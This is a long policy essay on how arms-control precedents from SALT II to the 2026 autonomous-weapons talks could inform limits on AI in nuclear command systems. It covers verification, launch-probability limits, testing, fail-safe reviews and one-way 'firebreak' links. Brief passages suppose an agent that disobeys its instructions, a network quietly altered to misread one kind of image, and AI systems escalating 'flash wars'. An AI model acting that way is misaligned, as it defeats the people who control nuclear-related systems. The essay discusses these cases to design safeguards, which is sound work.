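SALT II came with a long set of Agreed Statements and Common Understandings, which fixed what its terms meant and so determined what each side could build. For example, the treaty allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of light intercontinental missile. Engineers modify missiles constantly, so the negotiators needed to define when a modified missile became a new one. An Agreed Statement made a missile new if it differed from every existing type in its number of stages, type of propellant, length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them). For the measurements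 of size and weight, a Common Understanding required a difference of more than 5 per cent.

Suppose an old missile has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms. A modified version that carries 1,040 counts as the same type, and one that carries 1,080 counts as new. But if the other side puts the old missile's throw-weight at 1,050, the limit rises to about 1,102, and the version that carries 1,080 counts as the same type.

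Such a dispute arose after the Soviet Union began testing the SS-25 in 1983. It had already used its allowance of one new type on another missile, so it described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, a design from the 1960s. American officials calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was more than 5 per cent greater than the SS-13's. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight. The Soviet Union also encrypted much of the radio data from its test flights. SALT II prohibited this only where it impeded verification, and the two sides disagreed about when it did.

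The definition narrowed the argument from what "new" means to the weight of one old missile, but the two states needed an agreed measurement as well as an agreed threshold. The 1991 START I treaty addressed this by requiring them to exchange technical data, banning most encryption of test-flight data and allowing inspections.

SALT II never entered into force, because President Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still broadly kept to its main limits until 1986. Precise terms probably helped, since each side could tell what the other would count as a breach. They also gave President Reagan a specific charge to cite, based partly on the Soviet SS-25 missile, when he abandoned the limits.

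### A conference without a subject, and a glossary without a treaty

Three months after the test-detection talks ended, ten countries tried the same method on surprise attack at another Geneva conference, held from 10 November to 18 December 1958. The Western delegates wanted to study how observers might watch missiles, bombers and armies for signs of preparation. The Soviet delegates thought the danger came from foreign troops and nuclear weapons in central Europe, and wanted cuts in the troops and a ban on nuclear weapons in both German states. The West said these proposals were political and outside the conference's mandate. The East replied that observation without reductions would amount to spying. The conference ended without a joint report and did not meet again.

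This is weaker evidence than it first appears that talks fail without a shared subject, because each side's definition of the problem also matched its interests. The West wanted to see into a closed country, and the Soviet Union wanted American forces out of Germany, so a neutral definition of "surprise attack" would not have ended the quarrel. European states later adopted several measures against surprise attack without settling on a definition of it. In 1975 they agreed to announce large military exercises in advance, and in 1986 they accepted inspections of them. The failed conference was still useful in the West, where it exposed how little officials had thought about the subject and encouraged more serious study.

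The five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises agreed on a set of terms without a dispute, but their work did not produce a treaty. China led the working group, which published a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms in 2015 after about four years of work. Existing treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already used many of these terms, so the agreement was a smaller achievement than it might appear. The five states presented the glossary at that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, which ended without an agreed final document.

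No limit on weapons has followed from the glossary, so it is poor evidence that agreeing on vocabulary leads to controls. Translators and junior diplomats may have avoided some mistakes, and China gained experience of leading a technical project among the five, but these benefits are small. The closest match today is the pair of Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries on AI, which at least record where the two sides' meanings differ.

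### Treaties that left the main word undefined

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, but it does not define a nuclear weapon. Its drafters could have borrowed a definition from the 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, but they did not need one for the central cases, because no government doubted that a warhead was a nuclear weapon. They also banned "other nuclear explosive devices" to prevent the most obvious evasion, which was to describe a bomb as a tool for digging canals. Inspectors work with the quantity of plutonium and enriched uranium, which they can measure.

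The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to "manufacture" nuclear weapons but doesn't define where manufacture begins. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of weapons-related work until 2003, including computer modelling of nuclear explosions, but that the work had not gone beyond studies and the acquisition of certain skills. Governments could agree about what Iran had done and still disagree about whether a state that simulates a bomb has started to manufacture one.

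The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. It defines neither "nuclear weapon" nor "outer space", and it does not specify whether an object must circle the Earth completely to count as placed in orbit. The Soviet Union was already testing a missile that would enter orbit and come down on its target before completing a circuit. In November 1967, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said that this did not violate the treaty because the weapon would not make a full orbit and the tests carried no warhead. SALT II explicitly banned such missiles but never entered into force. START I banned them from 1994 until it expired in 2009, and no treaty in force bans them today. Still, no state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, although in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing one for use against satellites.

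The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than listing forbidden germs. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine but may not make tons of it. Because the ban is defined by purpose, it also covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972, which a list could not have done. Restraint by one state came before the treaty, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union or for a definition.

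The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. A better definition would not have stopped the programme, because filling weapons with anthrax already violated the convention's wording.

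The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention caused trouble in less obvious cases. In 2001, American journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without any germs, to learn how to defend against it. The government called the work defensive, but some specialists thought that building the weapon's casing broke the convention whatever the purpose. That year, the United States also rejected a draft verification protocol after more than six years of talks, partly because it doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a legitimate one.

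These treaties count against the strong claim that states must agree on terms first. Governments adopted all three without defining the main term, and two of them have restrained most states for half a century. The disputes were over borderline cases: a partial orbit, a simulation and a casing without germs. This gives some hope that a ban on software that launches nuclear weapons by itself could work without an agreed definition. There is much less hope for a rule about filters and forecasts, because the disputes would be over ordinary cases.

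### Practical steps between enemies

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to reach a leader in translation. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, which began as a pair of teleprinter circuits rather than a telephone. The agreement specified the cable route, a backup radio route, the equipment and the encoding. It did not need to define the "time of emergency" in which the line was to be used, because either side could send a message whenever it chose. American and Soviet leaders first used the line in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they explained the movements of their fleets to each other.

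The hotline depended on a narrow common understanding, because two machines had to exchange readable text. The Cuban missile crisis created the political will to build it. The two governments disagreed about Cuba, Berlin and much else, and they had not first agreed on how wars start.

In September 1971, during the SALT talks, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary", so they did not have to agree on a standard. They also promised to notify each other immediately of certain events that could create a risk of nuclear war, including an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, the detection of unidentified objects by missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or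 their communications.

The last of these duties could cover a warning radar that goes silent because software has disconnected it. The agreement's drafters did not have such software in mind, but the wording can still apply because they described the event that worried them without specifying its cause. The agreement's weakness is that each state decides for itself when an event is serious enough to report. After an exercise tape set off the American false alarm of November 1979, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain about the danger of such errors. The promise to notify had not removed his fear that some events would go unreported. China is not a party to the agreement, so it cannot be used unchanged for the US-China rivalry, which most discussion of AI now concerns.

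### More than a decade on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are the hardest case to judge, because governments took years to agree on a definition and still disagree about what it is for. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. States have met on LAWS since 2014, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that they decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

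Campaigners expected more from the next review conference, in 2021. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* reports that the conference gave the group another year of work, with ten days of meetings. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). This let states work on the contents of a rule while they disagreed about whether it would bind anyone. The campaign complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the group would keep gathering ideas and was far from negotiating an outcome.

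The draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still meets this definition if a person sets the type of target in advance or if it is used only to destroy objects. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but what that requires depends largely on the context.

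In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (October 2025), Liu named the definition and human control as the main disagreements and thought the group might well fail to reach consensus. The group reached consensus on 4 September 2026. An automatic United Nations transcript from the final hours shows how fine the distinctions had become. The chair recorded that a system falls within the definition because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended, and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose or primary function. He also explained that a particular formation counts as a "specific group of targets" if the attackers themselves have picked it out, but that a system remains within the definition if they give it a class of targets and it decides which objects to attack.

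The biological weapons negotiators defined their ban by purpose rather than capability. A capability test suits weapons better in one respect, because outsiders can examine what a machine does more easily than what its owner intends. It also covers more equipment. For example, an air-defence battery with a fully automatic mode would seem to count even if its crew normally approves every shot.

Those who see the long discussion as groundwork have a good case. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the characterisation the foundation for all the provisions that follow it. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting that September, the chair says the drafts moved delegations from political positions to legal, military and technical questions. The discussion also looks slower than it was, because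 the group had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years, fewer working days than the test-detection experts had in one summer.

The same transcript contains the best evidence for the other side. Russia welcomed the agreed report but said in the same speech that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Türkiye had accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and it opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Agreement on terms had not changed either government's position. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions, and argued that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing.

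The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The parties agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a proposal by seven countries to start negotiating a rule book failed.

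Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty was still possible. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risks, said that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year" while the weapons were in use. Both descriptions fit what the parties signed. Tegmark's criticism that states were delaying is stronger for 2026 than for earlier years, because the lack of a definition could no longer explain the refusal to negotiate, and the remaining obstacle was that some powerful states did not want to be bound.

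The consensus rule makes it harder to generalise from this case. The ICRC counted 163 states in support of a UN General Assembly committee's call in October for negotiations, which would have been enough in most bodies. Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined that ban. A treaty on nuclear command negotiated this way would have the same weakness as the nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

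Ten years of work on this definition would also settle little about nuclear command, because the definition covers weapons that find and attack targets. It would not cover a classifier in a warning centre or a language model that drafts options.

### Why software is harder to count

Most limits that the superpowers managed to verify applied to objects they could photograph, count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked alike from the outside, so inspectors distinguished them with a detector that measured the pattern of neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, since no method of examining a neural network yet gives evidence that experts everywhere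 would accept.

A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot detect which program is running in a command bunker. Counting the computers would not help much, because one machine can run a simple rule and a trained classifier on the same day. A state can also copy a program easily, so destroying a declared copy does not show that no others exist.

Software can also change after the inspectors leave. A missile will be the same length a few days after an inspection, but a warning program may have been updated. A SALT-style rule that counts a program as a new type once more than 5 per cent of it has changed would work poorly for a neural network, because the share of the network that has changed says little about how differently it behaves. Engineers can reorder the units inside a network, which moves most of its stored numbers, without changing any of its answers. They can also alter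 a small share of the numbers so that the network misreads one particular kind of image.

A workable definition would therefore have to refer to what the software does. The 2025 draft on autonomous weapons does this by asking states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. But each state would carry out its own review, and Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data. States could then disagree about a modification that only one of them had examined, whereas Soviet and American experts could argue about the throw-weight of the same missile.

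Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead the development of AI and that the technology may change during a negotiation. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that confidence-building measures are more promising for now. The hotline and the 1971 agreement fit that advice, since neither required anyone to count or inspect anything.

The main comparison is with nuclear weapons, but biological weapons may be the closer precedent. In both biology and AI, the equipment has civilian uses, companies own much of it, and outsiders can't easily see what makes it dangerous. If the precedent holds, a ban on certain uses of AI in nuclear command could be clear and widely accepted, yet secretly broken for years. But the incentives differ. The Soviet Union gained a weapon by cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas a state that secretly connects unreliable software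 to its own missile warning system also increases the danger to itself.

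## What standards and controls would have to specify

Before a state limits its own AI or negotiates limits with its rivals, officials have to decide which failure they want to prevent, how often they would tolerate it and who will check compliance. They would need precise answers to all three questions to set a maximum probability of accidental launch, but hardly any to set up a telephone line between duty officers.

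### A maximum probability of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan want nuclear-armed states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10 million per year. The limit would apply to a state's whole command system, with or without AI, and each state could choose how to meet it.

The idea comes from civil nuclear safety. American regulators at first prescribed particular safety features, such as backup systems, without calculating how likely each accident was. A 1975 study of reactor safety introduced such calculations. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material from a reactor should occur less than once in 1,000,000 years of operation. The commission illustrates this kind of rule with a skydiver's parachute, which must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or automatic device. Saltini and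 Pan think this approach suits AI because states will install different kinds of AI and a list of today's safeguards would soon be out of date.

To find out whether a system meets the limit, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows it past each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that software reports missiles that do not exist once in ten years. A separate system fails to correct 1 in 1,000 of these reports, operators miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and a leader launches on 1 in 10 of those that get through. The annual probability of an accidental launch from this fault is

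0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000001

or 1 in 10 million. Analysts would then add the figures for every other fault they could think of, and the total would have to stay within the limit.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the probability of a failure given the failures before it. If the separate system and the operators' screens rely on the same classifier, operators might miss half of the remaining reports instead of 1 in 100. The risk would then be fifty times higher, or 1 in 200,000.

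The proposed limit is also far below existing estimates of the danger. The false-alarm model described earlier gave a median of 0.9 per cent a year for a launch by the United States or Russia, 90,000 times the limit. Either that estimate is much too high or the two countries would exceed the limit before adding any AI. Saltini and Pan also suggest a simpler goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. This is easier to apply, because a state would only need to compare its system with and without the new software, and some of the unknown numbers would affect both results equally.

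### Testing for one failure in a million

Suppose software has the same probability p of failing in each independent trial. The chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials to make that chance no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that software has a failure rate below 1 in a million, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. If the software fails once, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

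Saltini and Pan's limit covers a full year, in which a warning centre may handle many alarms. If there were 150 a year and the software were the only safeguard against a launch, it could fail no more than once in 1.5 billion alarms, and testers would need 4.5 billion trials to show this. The event tree greatly reduces the testing needed because each safeguard can have a less strict limit. About 3,000 failure-free trials can support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for one safeguard, and 300 can support 1 in 100 for another. But testers then also have to show that the safeguards do not fail together.

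Making the trials independent is much harder than running them. At one simulated alarm a second, 3 million trials would take 35 days. Testers could reach that number by writing 300 scenarios and generating 10,000 variants of each. But if the software tends to pass or fail all the variants of a scenario together, the test is closer to 300 independent trials, which can support a limit of only 1 in 100. The scenarios may also leave out events their writers failed to imagine, such as the launch of a research rocket that looks like a Trident missile.

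Testers can use peacetime sensor records to measure false alarms, but those records contain no real nuclear attack and very few crises, so real data can cover only part of the testing.

One way to gather better data is to run new software on live sensor readings without showing its output to the officers on duty. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a table-top exercise in which some players would similarly test AI systems during a crisis but were not comfortable using them. At 150 alarms a year, a year without a failure would support a limit of about 1 failure in 50 alarms, and 20 years without one would support a limit of about 1 in 1,000. A substantial software update would restart the count.

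Civil nuclear engineers have the same difficulty with AI. A report on AI in their industry, quoted by MeriTalk, states that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". Even without AI, experience cannot confirm the reactor benchmark, because the world's power reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years. Regulators instead rely on event trees and on tests of valves, pumps and other parts, whose failures engineers understand much better than those of a neural network.

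Saltini and Pan accept that states may find the risk impossible to calculate with confidence, but think trying would still be worthwhile because it would reveal how little a promise of human control guarantees. Hellman points out that this kind of analysis can also identify paths to nuclear use that people would otherwise overlook, and a state can get that benefit by itself. The limit is much weaker as a promise between rivals, because each government could change its result tenfold by changing its guess about how a leader would react.

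### What American weapon safety rules cover

The United States has set numerical limits for its warheads for decades. An article for the Federation of American Scientists discusses a 1957 report by Sandia, a weapons laboratory, on acceptable probabilities of premature explosion. The best-known limits today, the one-in-a-billion and one-in-a-million figures given earlier, also concern accidental detonation. Engineers can support such figures by heating, dropping and crushing components, but they have no comparable way to test a president's response to a false alarm.

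American rules cover accidental launch too. *DoD Manual 3150.02* (2014) requires measures to prevent unintended launches, and to prevent deliberate ones except under emergency war orders or when "competent authority" directs them. An older Department of Defense manual provides for separate analyses of unauthorised and inadvertent launch. "Inadvertent" there means accidental or unintentional, which differs again from the usual meaning of "inadvertent war". A military standard, *MIL STD 1822*, includes a design requirement on "inadvertent programmed launch". An earlier U.S. Air Force instruction provides for a study of the likelihood of unauthorised launch whenever the service buys or significantly modifies a ground-launched missile system.

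These safeguards, like locks on the weapons, would not stop a president who believed a false alarm, because the order to launch would be valid. Other states that copied these safeguards to deal with AI in missile warning would not be addressing the main danger.

Even the word "launch" needs a definition. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2020) defines launching as igniting a rocket motor to propel a missile with a nuclear warhead into flight beyond the immediate area of its launch site. That is precise enough for missile engineers. A treaty with a numerical limit would also have to settle whether a bomber taking off with nuclear weapons counts as a launch, even though it can still turn back.

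The American rules on software may restrict AI more than their drafters intended. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) is mandatory for organisations that design, develop or modify such software. For critical programs, the Air Force uses a nuclear safety cross-check analysis, done by a team that is independent of the developer in its technical work, management and funding. The team checks that the program performs its safety functions correctly and has no unintended function that could violate nuclear safety.

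Reviewers can check the code of rule-based software for unintended functions. A neural network has no readable list of functions, and even a million successful trials would not rule out an unusual input triggering a dangerous one. Applied strictly, this requirement could keep neural networks out of critical launch software without a ban. It would probably not apply to a language model in an intelligence office, because that is not weapon software.

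The U.S. Air Force was rewriting the software criteria in June 2025 and expected to publish them later that year (*DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, 2025). The 2020 version is public. If a new public version explained whether trained models can qualify, and for which functions, other governments could learn more from it than from another general pledge.

### Fail-safe reviews and self-assessment

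A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of a state's nuclear weapons and related systems. Reviewers look for ways accidents, mistakes or unauthorised people could lead to nuclear use, and recommend remedies such as coded locks or rules that require two people to act together. The current campaign for such reviews builds on the work of a US advisory committee that reported in 1992, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. In 2022 Congress required a new US review, which ended in 2024.

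A state can carry out such a review without negotiating with anyone, but the reviewers still need clear terms of reference. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), warns that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Reviewers who examined only the missiles and the launch network would miss the conventional satellites and intelligence tools that feed into nuclear decisions.

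Rivals would learn little from a country's fail-safe review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that officials briefed Congress on the American review. A rival can know that the review took place, but not whether it found serious problems or whether anyone fixed them. A government could publish the reviewers' names, the kinds of system they examined and the number of recommendations it had carried out without describing any weakness.

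The campaign has support in several nuclear-armed states, though mostly from people who have left office. Signatories of the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) include a former commander of India's nuclear forces, a former Pakistani army chief and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. They asked the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to endorse fail-safe measures jointly around the 2026 NPT review conference. The European Leadership Network (2025) had urged France and Britain to lead by example, partly because it doubted that the United States would, and conceded that Russia and China might not follow. A French review would make French weapons safer even if they did not.

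Self-assessment is a milder version, in which officials check their own systems against a prepared list of risks. Bianco and Paul developed a framework for this that covers six technologies: AI, autonomous systems and drones, anti-satellite weapons, deepfakes, cyber operations and quantum technology. They assess the six together because the combined danger can exceed the sum of the separate ones, and offices that each assessed one technology might never consider the combinations. For example, an intruder might disable a warning satellite just as a faked video of a rival's leader appeared, and a language model might then summarise both as signs of an attack.

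Self-assessment is weak because the people who chose a system also judge it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that STRATCOM, several Pentagon offices and the agency that maintains the warheads write a standard method for assessing AI risks in NC3. Two Pentagon technology offices would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, so that officials considered AI alongside other decisions about modernising the arsenal. A standard method would make assessments easier to compare, but all the assessors would still work for the government that wanted the system.

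### Choosing uses, and restricting them

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin lists six conditions for judging individual uses of AI, each of which makes a use less risky. The table gives illustrative judgements of three cases against these conditions.

| Lin's condition | Predicting when a bomber part will fail | Identifying a missile launch | Proposing options in a crisis |
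|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | A few minutes at most | Depends on the crisis |
| Testers can compare the output with a known truth | Yes | For false alarms, usually | No |
| People can carry on without the AI | Yes | If they keep another route to the sensors | If they keep practising |
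| Someone can limit the damage from a failure | Yes | Only before a launch | Only before leaders act |

Lin suggests that the more conditions a use meets, the more likely it is to make sense, but he does not combine them into a score because they measure different things. Officials who only counted the conditions met could approve a use that met four but gave people no time to review the output and no way to limit the damage. A government could avoid this by making those two conditions compulsory for any use that affects a nuclear decision.

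The fifth condition would have mattered in 1979 if an AI had been combining all the early-warning data. Lin argues that such an AI would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape reproduces the data an attack would produce. Officers could catch such a mistake only if they could still call the sensor sites without going through the AI.

The six conditions belong to the fourth of Lin's five principles, that states can limit the risks from their own AI. His second principle is that the danger depends on a state's weapons and plans as well as its software. If a country gave up its silo-based missiles, it would not need to launch them on warning, and an error in the same classifier would be less dangerous. Lin takes no position on whether a country should do this. His fifth principle is that AI can also strengthen human control, for example by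 using the way people walk to recognise them at the entrance to a weapons site.

A restriction by function turns this kind of judgement into a rule. In a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Jill Hruby recommends banning fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until people understand the technology better. Restrictions on AI that informs decisions have to be more detailed. A rule for the warning radar discussed earlier might read: "Software may not disconnect a missile-warning sensor or withhold its data from the assessing officer without a person's approval."

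Even this sentence leaves questions open. Negotiators would have to list the sensors or describe them well enough to identify them. They would also have to decide whether software "withholds" a report by putting it at the bottom of a long list, and whether a person can approve a whole category of actions in advance. A state that adopted the rule alone could answer these questions itself. Two states could begin with the part they agreed on, such as physically disconnecting a sensor.

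The rule may also have to specify what people do with the output. Technical experts in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise thought an algorithm was easier to defend if officers treated its suggestions as ideas to verify rather than as already verified. A forecast is much less dangerous when an analyst uses it as a prompt to look for evidence than when it appears in a president's briefing.

### Breaks between automated actions and nuclear systems

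A rule against automatic actions works only if the software cannot bypass it. Technical breaks, which Kimball calls "firebreaks", would physically or digitally stop an automated action before it reached a nuclear system. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to develop specific options. The partners plan to test these options in table-top exercises for the United States, then ask specialists whether they would suit other nuclear-armed states.

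One possible break is a one-way link, with a light source on the sending side and a light detector on the receiving side, so data can travel in only one direction. If a warning radar sends its data to a conventional network through such a link, even an agent on that network that disobeys its instructions cannot send a command back to the radar. Another possible break is a switch that a person has to turn before a computer can disconnect a sensor.

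Wehsener and colleagues' participants worried about "flash wars", in which AI systems on opposing sides react to each other as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. Stock exchanges stop trading after a sudden fall in prices. A military version of this control might suspend automatic responses after a set number of interactions with a rival's network and call an officer. But a state cannot always pause its defences safely, and a rival could trigger the pause on purpose just before an attack.

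Breaks between systems block commands more easily than they block false information. A warning centre has to receive data, and a one-way link would pass on a classifier's mistake just as it would a genuine detection.

A state can build breaks into its own systems without any foreign agreement. If two states promised to keep their attacking AI agents out of each other's nuclear networks, each would have to tell its agents which networks to avoid. Hospitals in wartime can display a red cross, but a label on a nuclear network might attract an attacker. States may therefore prefer to name broad kinds of system, which would be safer than labeling individual networks but leave more room for mistakes.

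### Confidence-building measures

Wehsener and colleagues' study for the Institute for Security and Technology, which the US State Department sponsored, groups confidence-building measures into four kinds. States could announce limits on AI in particular systems, agree on standards for safety and responsible use, improve communication in crises, or share knowledge and train officials. The steps within each kind vary widely in difficulty. Communication steps range from an ambassador's WhatsApp message about an incident to a line connecting the American, Russian and Chinese leaders.

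Communication measures need the least agreement on terms. The Sisson–Jiang hotline would need equipment, trained staff and a rough list of events to report, but the two governments could use it even if they disagreed about whether an incident involved "AI". Computer emergency teams, which already handle cyberattacks in many countries, could add AI incidents to their work. The study also suggests a joint centre for tracing attacks, which would require much more trust because each state would have to give outsiders records from its own networks.

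Participants disagreed about the value of sharing test methods. Common methods would let states compare results, and a more reliable warning system on one side makes both sides safer. But a rival could use the shared methods to improve its weapons or find weaknesses. The technical participants thought states could publish standards and testing procedures without revealing sensitive methods. This seems more feasible for tests of false alarms than for tests of targeting, since neither side benefits when the other mistakenly detects incoming missiles.

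Training could address algorithm aversion as well as automation bias, since players in the exercise had more confidence in human sources than in machines. The study could not show whether greater familiarity with the machines would improve the players' judgment or only increase their trust. A joint course for American and Chinese officers could at least teach both groups the same examples of how classifiers fail.

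### What a state can show without revealing its software

Lin concludes that any international agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable", because a determined state could disguise the purpose of its code even from inspectors on site. This is a strong objection to banning a kind of software, as the moratorium on neural networks would, but a weaker one to an agreement about what people must do, because observers can watch some of what they do.

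A state could show foreign officers its written procedure for handling a warning and then let them attend an exercise. The exercise could include a false alarm, so that the visitors could see whether an officer called the sensor site before passing the alarm on. This would show that a crew can follow the procedure, but not that crews follow it on an ordinary shift. The host could also prepare the crew in advance.

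American nuclear forces already test their command system regularly. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* lists several tests, including simulated electronic launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. These tests help commanders estimate whether crews would receive and carry out a valid order, which is the "always" half of the always/never requirement. The detailed results are secret, and the institute found no clear public method for including the reliability of AI. States could add tests of whether crews stop an invalid warning and publish how many of these tests they held, even if they kept the scores secret.

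Inspectors could also examine how networks connect. A state might demonstrate a one-way link at a test site, or let inspectors trace the cables around one piece of equipment. It would probably not let them search a command bunker, so they could not rule out a second cable or a radio link elsewhere.

Cryptography offers a partial way to verify software without seeing it. A state can give a rival a program's digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. The rival cannot reconstruct the program from the fingerprint. After an incident, investigators whom both sides trusted could check that the program they received matched the fingerprint.

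A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting one party prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret data behind it. Wehsener and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge reviews. In one possible version, a state could give its rival the fingerprint of a warning classifier, and the rival would then supply 1,000 simulated sensor records. The state would run the classifier on them and prove that the program with that fingerprint labelled at least 990 correctly. Because the fingerprint came first, the state could not have adjusted the program to suit the test. The rival would learn the score but not which records fooled the classifier, so the test would be less useful for designing an attack.

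This would prove how one program performed on one set of records, but not that the same program was running in the warning centre, that no other program was running beside it, or that leaders would treat its output with care. Kimball also calls for independent audits and regular reports on AI in nuclear operations. Auditors with security clearances could answer some of these questions for their own government, but a rival would still have to decide whether to believe them.

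### Ranking the proposals

The table starts with the proposals that need the least agreement between rivals.

| Proposal | What rivals must agree on first | Can one state adopt it alone? | What a rival could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fail-safe reviews, self-assessment and Lin's conditions | Nothing | Yes | That a review took place and what it covered |
| 2. Technical breaks in a state's own systems | Nothing | Yes | A demonstration of the equipment |
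| 3. Hotlines and incident notices | Equipment and a rough list of events | Notices yes, hotlines no | Whether messages arrive and get answers |
| 4. A ban on software that launches weapons by itself | What counts as a person's order | Yes | Launch procedures in an exercise |
| 5. Rules on filtering, forecasting and proposing options | Which functions and systems the rules cover, and what counts as approval | Yes, with its own definitions | Procedures and staffing |
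| 6. A shared testing standard | What counts as a failure, which data to use and how to score results | Only as a national standard | Test scores, perhaps with proofs |
| 7. A maximum probability of accidental launch | All of the above that affect the calculation, and how to estimate human error | Only as a national target | The method, but not convincing evidence of the result |

Reviews come first because a government can act on what it finds even if no other government shares its terms or believes its account. Breaks come next because engineers have to choose which connections to cut, though they can do this from their own plans. A hotline needs another government to take part, but that government does not have to accept the caller's explanation.

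The ban on automatic launch ranks below the hotline because the parties would need to decide whether a leader who switches on a system like Perimeter in a crisis has given a launch order. They could agree today to ban software that fires without any human involvement. Rules on filtering and forecasting need more work because the parties would dispute everyday uses, starting with whether warning sensors are part of NC3.

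A shared testing standard ranks below those rules because people can agree that an officer must approve an action without agreeing on how often the software is wrong. The launch limit comes last because it depends on test results and on estimates of how officers and leaders would behave in a crisis that nobody has observed. A government could still use the limit as a private design target without foreign agreement. If it used event trees at home for several years, it would also learn whether its own experts could agree on the number before it asked a rival to accept one.
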